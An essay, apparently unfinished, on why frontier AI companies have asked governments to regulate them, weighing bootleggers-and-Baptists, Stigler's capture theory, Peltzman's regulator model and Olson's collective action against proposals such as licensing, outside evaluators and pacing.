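# Bootleggers and Baptists, regulatory capture and mixed motives: why AI companies ask to be regulated

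## The question and the ideas it needs

Since 2023 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies have asked governments to regulate the technology those companies sell. Economists have had explanations for this kind of request since the 1970s, and most of them are unflattering to the company. One is called "bootleggers and Baptists", after the churchgoers who supported bans on Sunday liquor sales on principle and the illegal liquor sellers who supported the same bans because they gained customers. Critics of the AI companies often speak instead of "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has deliberately steered away from the public interest and towards its own. The companies reply that the technology is dangerous and that they mean what they say. The subject is hard mostly because the same company could be both sincere and self-interested.

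### Asking for rules

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee that government action would be critical to limiting the dangers of increasingly powerful AI systems, as O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (2023). Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) proposed licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability, tests by the company and by outsiders before release, and publication of the results. The industry had no single position even then. On the same panel Christina Montgomery of IBM argued against a new agency, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Other technology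 leaders, SecurityWeek noted, welcomed some oversight but warned against heavy-handed rules, which is closer to the usual corporate line.

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, and New York enacted the RAISE Act. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. In November he proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

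Washington has mostly declined the companies' requests for regulation. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably to the September essay. But Saunders (2026) notes in *AIPolitics 29* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on television that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, and that David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off approach, told Amodei to go ahead and stop pretending to need permission. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

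Companies usually fight rules that cost them money, so it looks odd that AI companies ask to be regulated. It looks less odd when compared with older industries, where regulated businesses can come to favour their rules. When Joskow and Noll (1981) surveyed the research on American regulation in *Regulation in Theory and Practice*, economists agreed almost unanimously that the government should stop controlling prices and entry in several competitive industries. Attempts to end these controls in trucking and telecommunications still met stiff resistance. Joskow and Noll thought this was partly because the people who would gain from deregulation were scattered, while those who would lose from it had organisations. The AI companies differ in that they asked for regulation before much of it existed.

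Asking for regulation may also be merely tactical. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* suggested that a company expecting regulation benefits from welcoming it and helping to shape it. This explanation fits 2023 better than September 2026, when the Speaker was telling companies to look after safety themselves. It may fit again now because two large states have laws and Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects that change in control to affect who writes the federal rules.

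### What the rules would require, and who would pay

The requests concern frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few because training costs so much. Altman told the Senate that training takes advanced algorithms, a great deal of data and substantial computing infrastructure, and that a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with capital and supercomputers. Most proposals apply only above a threshold, so a shop that puts a chatbot on its website would have no new duties. Altman suggested a threshold based on capability, but later laws and bills have tended to use computing power, spending or revenue, which are easier to measure.

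Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing a model. The developer would pay for tests and lawyers, wait months for a decision, and lose the product if refused. Taxpayers would fund the licensing agency unless fees covered its costs.

Safety reports cost much less, and the expense is mainly staff time. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that came with Amodei's June proposals, would require developers to publish how they evaluate catastrophic risks, a "system card" on the capabilities and risks of each frontier model, and regular reports on their overall risk. California and New York already require the first two. A company that already writes such documents pays almost nothing extra, while a newcomer has to hire people to write them.

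Outside testing costs more, and who pays for it affects whether it works. In Anthropic's framework the developer hires an independent evaluator, so presumably the developer pays. Amodei has also proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. Karpf asks who pays their salaries. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argues that if the evaluators earn that much, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and that if they earn a fifth of it, they will sooner or later apply for a job there. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and Karpf answers that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can levy fines. The November essay partly answers that objection, since embedded evaluators are now among the five principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s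 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A legal mandate would not by itself settle who pays the evaluators or how much they earn.

Under liability, the developer or its insurer compensates people after the product has harmed them, and pays nothing if no harm occurs or no court traces the harm to the model. Without liability, the victims bear the losses. Nobody has to apply for permission, so a small company with a harmless product faces little expense at the start. A lawsuit may ruin a company later, but the threat of one is a weaker deterrent to a company with no assets.

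Limits on speed are the newest proposal in Washington, but Alaga and Schuett had already suggested in *Coordinated pausing* that frontier developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei now wants a legal speed limit for AI systems that build their successors, and Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The main drawback is delay, both to developers' revenue and to whatever good the next model would have done for everyone else. Amodei can hardly consider that drawback small, since he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within a decade.

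### Two accounts of regulation

On the public-interest account, governments regulate to correct harms that markets ignore. A factory that doesn't have to pay for the damage it does to a river pollutes more than it otherwise would. Likewise, a developer bears little of the damage when its model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, so it will probably spend less on safeguards than the damage warrants. Competition makes this worse. Altman says OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before its public release; a rival that skipped this work could have gained a six-month lead. Amodei calls this "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". A rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, so a careful company would have good reason to ask for one.

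The public-interest account does a poor job of describing what regulators do. Joskow and Noll called it "obviously incorrect" because agencies kept making decisions that lowered economic welfare by the usual measures. This was partly a problem with the measures, which leave out things people want from government, such as fair procedure. But politicians and officials also respond to their own incentives, as producers and consumers do, and those incentives may not serve the general good.

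In the version of the private-interest account that George Stigler and other "Chicago School" economists developed, well-organised groups seek regulation because it transfers income to them, and they repay politicians with votes and contributions. If so, it makes sense to ask whose income a safety law protects.

Joskow and Noll were not satisfied with this either. A politician who wants power more than money may tell unorganised voters what they are losing, which puts some limit on how much a rule can take from them. They also saw a problem with the tests. Researchers had no good independent measure of political power, so they tended to identify the powerful groups by looking at who had gained, and no result could then count against the theory. Someone studying AI regulation could make the same mistake by attributing a law that favours Anthropic to Anthropic's influence and a law that hurts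 it to somebody else's. An inefficient regulation may also be worth keeping, because every real institution falls short of the textbook's perfect market and the useful comparison is with the available alternatives.

### Rents, barriers to entry and the advantage of being few

A private interest usually hopes to get a rent from a rule, meaning income above what a firm would earn under open competition. Rents attract competitors, who drive prices down until the rent is gone. A lasting rent therefore needs a barrier to entry, which is a cost or legal requirement that new firms must meet before they can compete.

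Occupational licences are the standard example. They are supposed to protect customers from incompetent practitioners, but they also limit how many people can offer the service. Joskow and Noll cite studies that found higher prices for eyeglasses in states that restricted advertising by optometrists. Higher prices alone don't show whether customers are worse off, because better service costs more. We also need to know whether quality rose, and whether customers would have chosen the cheaper service had they known what they were buying. Joskow and Noll found surprisingly little evidence on quality and, despite their suspicion, called the case against professional licensing "scientifically unproved". We would need to answer the same two questions about a licence to train AI models.

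The US sugar programme creates a rent whose size can be estimated in dollars. The government limits imports and lends to processors on terms that support a minimum price. In 2022 refined beet sugar sold wholesale for 52.3 cents a pound in the United States, while refined sugar sold for 24.2 cents on the world market, though the programme accounts for only part of the gap. *Sugar Program* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, estimates that producers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year, or roughly $100,000 to $190,000 for the average sugar farm, while consumers pay about $3 to $10 each. Sugar users lose about $1 billion a year more than producers gain, and Congress has reauthorised the programme several times since 1981.

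In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why the many put up with it. A benefit such as a higher price or a repealed tariff goes to everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to get it. Each member therefore compares the time and money it would take to act with their own share of the gain, not the group's total gain.

As an invented example, imagine that a lobbying campaign to keep the sugar programme costs $1 million a year. The largest 1 percent of sugar farms, about 140 farms, plant a quarter of the acreage. If the gains are proportional to acreage, each of these farms gets roughly $2.5 million to $4.8 million a year and would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. A consumer who paid for an opposing campaign would spend $1 million to save $10. Consumers could split the bill for less than a cent each, but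 each does better by letting the others pay, because if the price falls, it falls for everyone.

Olson concluded that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest, even when they agree on what it is, unless something compels them or rewards them separately. Doctors, for example, joined the American Medical Association for its journal and for help with malpractice suits, and their dues funded its lobbying. Industries with few firms can often act together without compulsion or separate rewards. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. In a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business.

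Small numbers help a group, but they do not decide everything. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, point to empirical findings that conflict with the theory and think they make sense, because a larger group has more resources and more people who might contribute. A cause with millions of sympathisers can rely on a few who have money or conviction. Sugar is not a pure case either. The programme survives even though confectioners have their own trade groups and lose heavily from it (one study in GAO's review estimated that it had made their workforce 31 percent smaller).

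Frontier developers fit Olson's description of a group that can organise, because there are few of them and each has billions at stake. The public is in the opposite position, even if the risks from AI are as grave as Amodei believes, because a person with a great deal to lose may still see that one more letter to a senator changes nothing. But Olson's theory does not predict what the developers will ask for, and they could as easily combine to keep regulation away. Olson also limited his claim about business power to questions of special importance to one industry, and thought business as a whole was much less dominant on broad national questions. AI regulation may have changed from an industry question into a national one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described it as a possible "defining issue of the era", and this wider importance may be one reason the chief executives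 have got so little of what they asked for.

### Belief, gain and merit

People arguing about these companies tend to mix up what a speaker believes, what the speaker gains, and whether the proposed rule is good. Amodei complains of accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture as if they were much the same. Critics who allege hype or doomerism mean that a speaker's claims overstate what AI can do or how badly things will go. An accusation of capture is about the rule and how it came about, and to support it a critic has to show that the industry steered the rule and that the public is worse off as a result.

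Unusually, Karpf's essay addresses all of these matters and gives different answers. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, citing as evidence that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require everyone to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Yet Karpf calls the proposals potentially good ideas before criticizing the details. The objection about evaluators' salaries would be just as strong if a charity had made the proposal.

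Each question needs its own evidence. We can judge whether people believe what they say by looking at what they said before they could profit from it and what they have given up since. Judging gain requires knowing who profits and by how much. Altman told the senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough for health insurance. That was relevant to his personal gain, but not to how licences would affect OpenAI and its investors, or to whether licences were a good idea.

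One has to judge a rule by its effects once it is in force, since good intentions are a poor guide to them. Joskow and Noll describe the early years of federal workplace safety inspection in the United States, which had a respectable purpose. Most firms could expect an inspection about once a decade, and the average fine for failing one was about $170.

A company's motive matters when the public has only its word to rely on. Frontier developers know things about their unreleased models that outsiders cannot check. If a developer stands to gain from claiming that a model is dangerous, or that it is safe, listeners are right to discount the claim. The motive matters much less once outsiders can test the model themselves.

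## Regulation as something an industry buys: Stigler's theory

George Stigler, the economist behind the best-known version of the private-interest account, had earlier thought that regulation did very little. In the early 1960s, he and his colleague Claire Friedland studied the regulation of electricity prices. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they thought customers and capital could move too easily for regulators to have much effect. Stigler gave up this view as evidence from other industries accumulated. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He allowed exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and thought the same theory would explain those too.

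### What an industry can want from the state

Stigler began by asking why the American oil industry wanted import quotas rather than a cash subsidy. The quotas then in force cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and by his reckoning the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. His answer was that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner who entered the industry to collect it. The official justification for the quotas was national defence, but a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the money.

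An industry can still benefit from cash subsidies. US airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, whether or not they carried mail. But Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and federal deposit insurers had reduced the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent. Regulators could also let new firms in and then slow their growth. A new savings and loan company, for example, could not attract deposits by paying a higher dividend than its established neighbours.

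An industry may also want the state to suppress or encourage related products. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine, a substitute, and encourage bread, a complement. Finally, an industry may want the state to fix prices, because even firms that face no new competitors can undercut one another. A federal ban on paying interest on checking accounts, for example, helped keep banks from outbidding one another for deposits.

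Industries rarely get these favours in the form they would choose. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent. The cost and delay of federal reviews raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 percent. Outsiders also get a say, which is why railways had such trouble closing unprofitable lines.

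### What it pays, and why voters let it

Besides votes and campaign contributions, an industry can offer a political party businessmen to raise funds and jobs for party workers. Stigler also conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so an industry can reward a legislator by sending business to his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who was a doctor.

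Olson had already explained why consumers seldom organise against such regulation. Stigler added an argument about voting itself. Someone choosing between a train and a plane decides only for themselves, when they want to travel, whereas a voter helps decide for everybody, on a fixed date, by choosing a representative who will vote on hundreds of other matters. Voters therefore have little reason to study any one issue. Strong preferences, including many held by minorities, affect policy through this process, while weak ones do not. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone more obliging, and won't gain enough votes from people who mildly dislike oil quotas to make up for it.

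Stigler therefore saw little point in criticizing regulators. Economists often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways, and he compared this to criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he argued, people would have to change its political support and what its members were rewarded for.

### The evidence from trucks and licences

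By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler reasoned that if interest groups had shaped the limits, states where farmers owned many trucks should allow heavier ones. States where railways carried freight over long distances should also allow heavier trucks, because trucks could not yet compete over those distances. He also took account of road quality, because the public would worry about heavy trucks damaging poor roads.

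For four-wheel trucks all of this held, and the three variables together accounted for half of the variation between states. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. The results for six-wheel trucks were weaker. The same variables accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler's text says that all three variables were. His most convincing evidence is that Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound load on trucks serving one railway station but only 7,000 pounds on trucks serving two or more, which would compete with the railway. That difference is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads.

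However, the railways wanted the weight limits, which regulated trucks. The case is good evidence that private interests shape regulation, but it does not show an industry acquiring its own regulation.

Occupational licensing is closer to Stigler's thesis, but his results for it were weaker. He expected an occupation to get licences earlier in states where it was larger and more concentrated in cities, and tested this on eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted, but many of the other 13 were in the opposite direction. Stigler called the results "not robust" and blamed crude data. He also found that licensed professions earned more than unlicensed ones, on average $8,741 against $5,768. But the pay figures came from the 1960 census, long after most of the licences were introduced, so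 the higher pay could as easily be a result of licensing as a cause.

In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) considered the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, ran a critique noting that two brief case studies of state rules hardly cover regulation in general.

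### Peltzman's regulator

Stigler's account leaves unclear why an industry that can buy regulation does not buy a full monopoly. Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, answered this in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) by modeling the regulator's problem mathematically.

Suppose a regulator sets the price p of a product and wants as much political support as possible. Support is M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. Buyers dislike high prices, so M falls as p rises. Producers reward whoever makes them richer, so M rises with π. Profit in turn depends on the price and on the cost of production c, which gives π = f(p, c). Raising the price raises profit until it reaches the monopoly price, beyond which the lost sales cost more than the higher price brings in. The regulator's best price satisfies

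M_p + M_π · f_p = 0

Here M_p is the effect of a slightly higher price on support, with profit held fixed, and it is negative. M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, and f_p is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. The equation means that at the regulator's best price, a small increase would lose as much support from buyers as it gained from producers. Rearranging gives f_p = −M_p / M_π, which is positive. Profit would therefore still rise if the price did, so the regulator has set the price below the monopoly price, where f_p is zero.

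Suppose that at a price of p dollars, customers buy 100 − p units of a product that costs $20 to make. Profit is then π = (p − 20)(100 − p), and a monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. If the regulator's support is M = π − 20p, the equation becomes −20 + (120 − 2p) = 0, and the regulator sets the price at $50. Compared with monopoly, the industry loses only $100 in profit, while buyers pay a sixth less. The regulator can always make this kind of trade near the monopoly price, because small price changes there barely affect profit. This regulator also wouldn't hold the price at $20, because raising it to $21 would add 79 to support through higher profit and subtract only 20 through the higher price.

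Each group gets something because each has some political weight. If buyers did not react to price at all, M_p would be zero and the industry would get its monopoly. If they reacted four times as strongly as in the example, the price would stay at cost and the industry would get nothing.

A similar calculation could apply to how strict a safety law is, even though the law does not set a price. A politician who wanted to help the largest AI companies would probably still exempt start-ups, because the exemption would please many people and do the large companies little harm.

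Stigler's theory fits some kinds of regulation better than others. Joskow and Noll separate rules on health, safety, the environment and product quality, which spread in the 1970s, from rules on prices and entry. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's later view that capture fits trucking and occupational licences, but that problems with the theory soon surfaced, prominently in environmental regulation. AI safety laws mostly belong with the health and safety rules, but a licence belongs to both categories because it pursues safety by controlling who may enter the market.

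### A licence to train AI

Altman told the Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that his first step would be to create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", Fox News reported. The agency could also revoke the licence. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) described the proposed agency as a US or global body. Senators including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker liked the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

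Altman said that new laws should not stop innovation from smaller companies, small-scale researchers or open-source models, which anyone can download and run (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Some rules might still be necessary for them, but intensive licensing would apply only above a threshold. He was thinking more of future systems than of the models of 2023. He also saw an advantage in having few companies at the frontier, because there would be fewer to watch, though he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University on the same panel, warned directly of capture, saying that rules could be so burdensome that only big companies could meet them.

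The licence would not have brought a subsidy, but it would have controlled entry, another of Stigler's four benefits. The exemption for small companies does not eliminate this concern, because a small company has to grow to become a serious competitor to OpenAI, and on reaching the threshold it would face the tests, the legal work and the wait. The savings and loan rule similarly let newcomers exist but made it hard for them to grow.

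Licensing might also have suppressed open models, which are a substitute for OpenAI's products. Someone who can run a good model on their own computers has less reason to pay for ChatGPT. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall it, so an agency that relied on the power to withdraw licences might well refuse them to powerful open models. Altman's assurances were about models below the licensing threshold, which are the least likely to take OpenAI's customers.

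The licence would not have fixed prices, so licensed developers could still have undercut one another. If they did, customers would keep much of what the companies might otherwise have gained. The company would also face a risk from its regulator. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that an agency with great power over frontier developers could demand backdoors or retaliate against companies that had fallen out of political favour.

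Some features of the proposal fit both accounts of regulation. Stigler would expect special treatment for small firms, as with the small refiners, but someone worried only about catastrophe would also exempt them, because their models are less dangerous. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that Altman said the United States should act first but that "to be effective we do need something global". A cartel needs global rules because Stigler thought it impossible to regulate only part of an integrated market, and a safety regime needs them too if a dangerous model can come from anywhere.

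Congress did not create the agency. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest training runs, but not to get permission for them. The Trump administration revoked it, replaced it with a deregulatory order and, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recounts, gave the federal AI safety institute a different remit. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

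A follower of Stigler could attribute the failure to the opposition. IBM argued against a new agency, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), includes a letter from Stability AI, which was known for its open models. Stigler's theory could also explain Altman's change of position, since a licence that binds only American companies is worth less when foreign ones are catching up. But these explanations identify the powerful groups by looking at who won, which is the mistake Joskow and Noll warned against.

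Large technology companies may not usually behave this way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because industry might capture it, even without corruption. Yet it concedes that these companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

### Are AI safety rules especially easy to capture?

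In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in the journal *AI & Society* in August 2025, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf describes capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. His abstract, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, argues for caution about AI safety rules rather than for having none.

Metcalf assumes that regulations on new technology are prone to capture. Stigler's cases give this some support, but they concern prices, entry and freight. Peltzman's doubts about the rules of the 1970s also apply here, and an industry may find safety rules harder to obtain than a trucking certificate.

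*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that draws on Metcalf, names three features of AI that make capture easier: information asymmetry, rapid innovation and the concentration of resources. A regulator would depend on the companies for information and probably for staff. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that people who move between the industry and its regulator can come to share a self-serving view of the risks. But a company that knows more than its regulator can also use that advantage to hide dangers and avoid rules. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation, which is close to the opposite of a protective licence.

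Rapid innovation presumably helps the industry because the government must keep revising its rules, and each revision is another chance to lobby. But innovation also makes any particular favour less durable. If training becomes cheaper, a threshold that shelters the leading companies this year may protect nobody in three years.

The concentration of resources is the part of the argument closest to Stigler's theory, and Olson's work on small groups supports it. But AI companies sell to other businesses, many of which are also large and well organised and may resist rules that raise prices. Stigler found that states with many livestock began licensing veterinarians later, because livestock owners there would have had to pay the higher fees.

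Metcalf then argues that captured rules would do harm by entrenching incumbents and shutting out smaller developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes the same mechanism: large developers can afford heavy compliance costs that others cannot. This seems correct, but the fact that companies gain from a rule doesn't show that they captured it. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models one firm that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it to a particular use. Well-placed rules on both can make both firms better off, though weak rules aimed mainly at the second can leave safety investment lower than no rules would.

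Finally, he argues that existing proposals for preventing capture are not good enough. One proposal is a regulatory market, in which many private regulators oversee AI companies under government supervision. *Both eyes open* suggests that a diverse set of regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than a single public one, but this is a conjecture because its model leaves out capture. If companies could choose their regulator, they might choose the most lenient one.

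The argument is a good reason to design an AI regulator carefully. It is less persuasive on the word "especially", which requires a comparison with other industries. Aircraft makers are few and rich, and they know more about their products than any official does. Flying still became very safe under regulation, although Boeing's role in certifying its own 737 MAX shows that the danger is real.

### Why the rules need a moral case

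Nobody told the Senate that a licence would be good because it would make OpenAI richer, but Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain why anyone would bother to give a better reason. In the theory, the industry gives politicians votes and money in return for regulation, and the public isn't paying attention, so the deal should need no public argument. Yet even the oil quotas came with a defence justification, which Stigler thought would get "uproarious laughter at the Petroleum Club".

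*Law Proofing the Future* describes another case, from the early regulation of lifts. In 1919 New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning and required employers to give them seats. The governor said protecting the health of women and minors was an important duty of the state. Within months women were complaining that the law's real purpose was to give their jobs to men. If the women were right, the men had used the state to get rid of a substitute, as the butter producers wanted to. But Stigler's theory does not explain why the law needed the argument about health, or what difference it made if the governor believed it.

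One could extend the theory to cover moral arguments. Stigler did mention programmes "to educate (or uneducate)" people whose votes matter, and a good story makes it harder for voters to work out who gains. In Peltzman's terms, it would make M_p less negative, so buyers would withdraw less political support for each price rise. That explains why an industry would want a moral case, but not why some moral cases persuade people and others get laughed at, or why people with nothing to gain make them. Marcus, for example, also wanted an AI agency, though he had no frontier model to sell. The economist Bruce Yandle built his model of bootleggers and Baptists around the need for such people.

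## Bootleggers and Baptists: how the coalition works

Yandle developed the model after a government job that left him confused. In 1976 he joined the president's Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed regulations and expected to teach the regulators some economics. Some rules seemed needlessly expensive. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a single target for each plant would have controlled pollution just as well for much less money. But as Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics, and some industries were afraid he would get rid of the expensive rules.

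Yandle decided that regulators were minimising their own costs, not society's. A simple rule that treats everyone alike is easier to enforce and gives officials fewer decisions to get wrong. Officials also avoid trouble with a legislator by considering the industries in that legislator's district. Companies and unions wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses. A carefully written rule could give them that protection while the public thought it served only the public interest.

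### What each side supplies

The model is named after churchgoers and illegal liquor sellers, who both wanted Sunday closing laws. Yandle added that regulators were content too, because such laws are easy to administer. According to a tribute by his colleague Richard McKenzie in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), Yandle grew up in Georgia, where people talked about bootleggers in the woods who backed the churches' campaigns. The 1983 article gives the story only a few lines and no evidence, so it is best read as an illustration.

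In Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Baptists loudly give a public reason for the rule, while the much less visible bootleggers "grease the political machinery" with part of what they expect to earn. A politician can then accept the bootleggers' support while voters feel they are endorsing a decent cause. The economist Dwight Lee, in the Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* (2015), adds that bootleggers are more persistent, whereas Baptists tend to be less organised and to care more about noble intentions than about the details of legislation.

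Yandle called his model a footnote to the work of Stigler and Peltzman. The model explains how public-interest arguments can serve private interests. He claimed that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions were enough alone: "It takes both." Companies that seek favours without a moral argument sometimes get into trouble. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking* (McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel, 2019) mentions Amazon, which cancelled a second headquarters in New York City after a public backlash against the $3 billion in subsidies it had obtained.

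Lee makes the weaker claim that either group can succeed alone but is less likely to, and he thinks bootleggers would do better alone than Baptists. One lasting rule with only one kind of supporter would be a counterexample to the claim that both groups are necessary, but testing Lee's version requires comparing how often different coalitions win.

### What the coalition writes into a rule

Stigler's theory already covered who gets regulation. Yandle's model also has implications for how the regulation is worded, because bootleggers care about details that many Baptists would not notice. For example, Baptists might well support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, since they want less competition and just as much drinking.

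In environmental law, Yandle expected bootleggers to prefer rules that prescribe a technology. A company that already uses the technology gains when everyone else has to buy it, and gains more if it owns the patent. A performance standard sets a result and lets each company choose how to reach it, which favours whichever company can do so at the lowest cost. A tax on emissions would also encourage low-cost solutions, but Yandle doubted that any firm had ever lobbied for more taxes.

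He also expected stricter limits for new and expanding plants than for existing ones. Such limits are a barrier to entry and can work rather like a cartel, because established producers need not agree to restrict output if the law makes it expensive for anyone to add to it. Lee describes a similar attention to detail among American carmakers, who supported the Obama administration's fuel economy standards. The standards spared them a patchwork of state rules, many of them stricter, and were more lenient on light trucks, a very profitable market in which American companies had an advantage over Asian ones.

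Finally, Baptists help enforce the rule. Churchgoers can report a bar that opens on Sunday to the police, which an illegal liquor seller can hardly do. Environmental groups likewise sue companies over technical violations of federal statutes, which is easier than proving in court that a polluter has harmed somebody. If the statute protects established producers, the lawsuits protect them too, at no cost to them.

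These details have other possible explanations. ThomasH, a reader commenting on Econlib (2014), suggested that laws restrict the sale of alcohol because a ban on drinking would cost too much to enforce. This seems right to me, if incomplete, since the police can watch a shop more easily than every kitchen in town. National Prohibition also banned making, selling and transporting alcohol but not drinking it, and bootleggers did not write the Eighteenth Amendment. ThomasH also pointed out that new plants may get stricter limits because nobody owns them yet and can lobby for them. Yandle's own account of regulators who like simple rules would explain some rules that prescribe a technology, even without bootleggers.

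### Scrubbers and owls

Scrubbers remove sulphur from a power plant's smoke. On Yandle's account, the 1977 Clean Air Act required them at every new coal-fired plant, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Plants could also reduce pollution by burning western coal, which contained less sulphur than eastern coal, but the rule made western coal much less attractive.

Suppose that a new plant can burn eastern coal for $50 million a year or western coal, which gives off a fifth as much sulphur, for $60 million. A scrubber costs another $20 million a year and removes 80 percent of the sulphur. If the law only limits emissions to the level of unscrubbed western coal, the plant will burn western coal for $60 million, because eastern coal with a scrubber costs $70 million. If the law requires a scrubber with either coal, western coal costs $80 million, so the plant burns eastern coal instead. It emits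 as much sulphur as under the first law, and its customers pay $10 million more a year.

The numbers are invented, but the actual winners and losers fit them. Yandle reports that groups tied to eastern coal and most environmental groups celebrated the statute, while western miners and electricity consumers had no reason to. Air quality may also have suffered, because power companies have a reason to keep old, dirty plants running when new ones are expensive.

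An environmentalist who understood the rule could still have sincerely supported it. Burning western coal in a plant with a scrubber would be cleaner than either measure alone, and an inspector can easily see whether a plant has a scrubber. But the rule gave plants little reason to do both. Celebrating a clause also doesn't prove that a group wrote it, though Lee says outright that eastern coal interests used their political influence to shape the policy.

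Yandle's other main case concerns the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations put millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest off limits to loggers. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Yandle quotes, the timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the limits also took more than five million acres of competing federal timberland off the market and sent lumber prices "through the roof". Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81 percent from a year earlier.

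This shows that Weyerhaeuser profited from the limits protecting the owl, but a bootlegger in Yandle's sense must also support the limits because they are profitable. His closest evidence for this is the *Journal*'s report that the company employed wildlife biologists to look for owl habitat, though not on its own timberland. That is suggestive, but it is not evidence that the company lobbied for the restrictions, and the courts might have imposed them anyway.

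### From coincidence to payment

Yandle later wrote a book on the model with his grandson, the economist Adam Smith. The book describes four ways the groups can interact, which the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) summarises.

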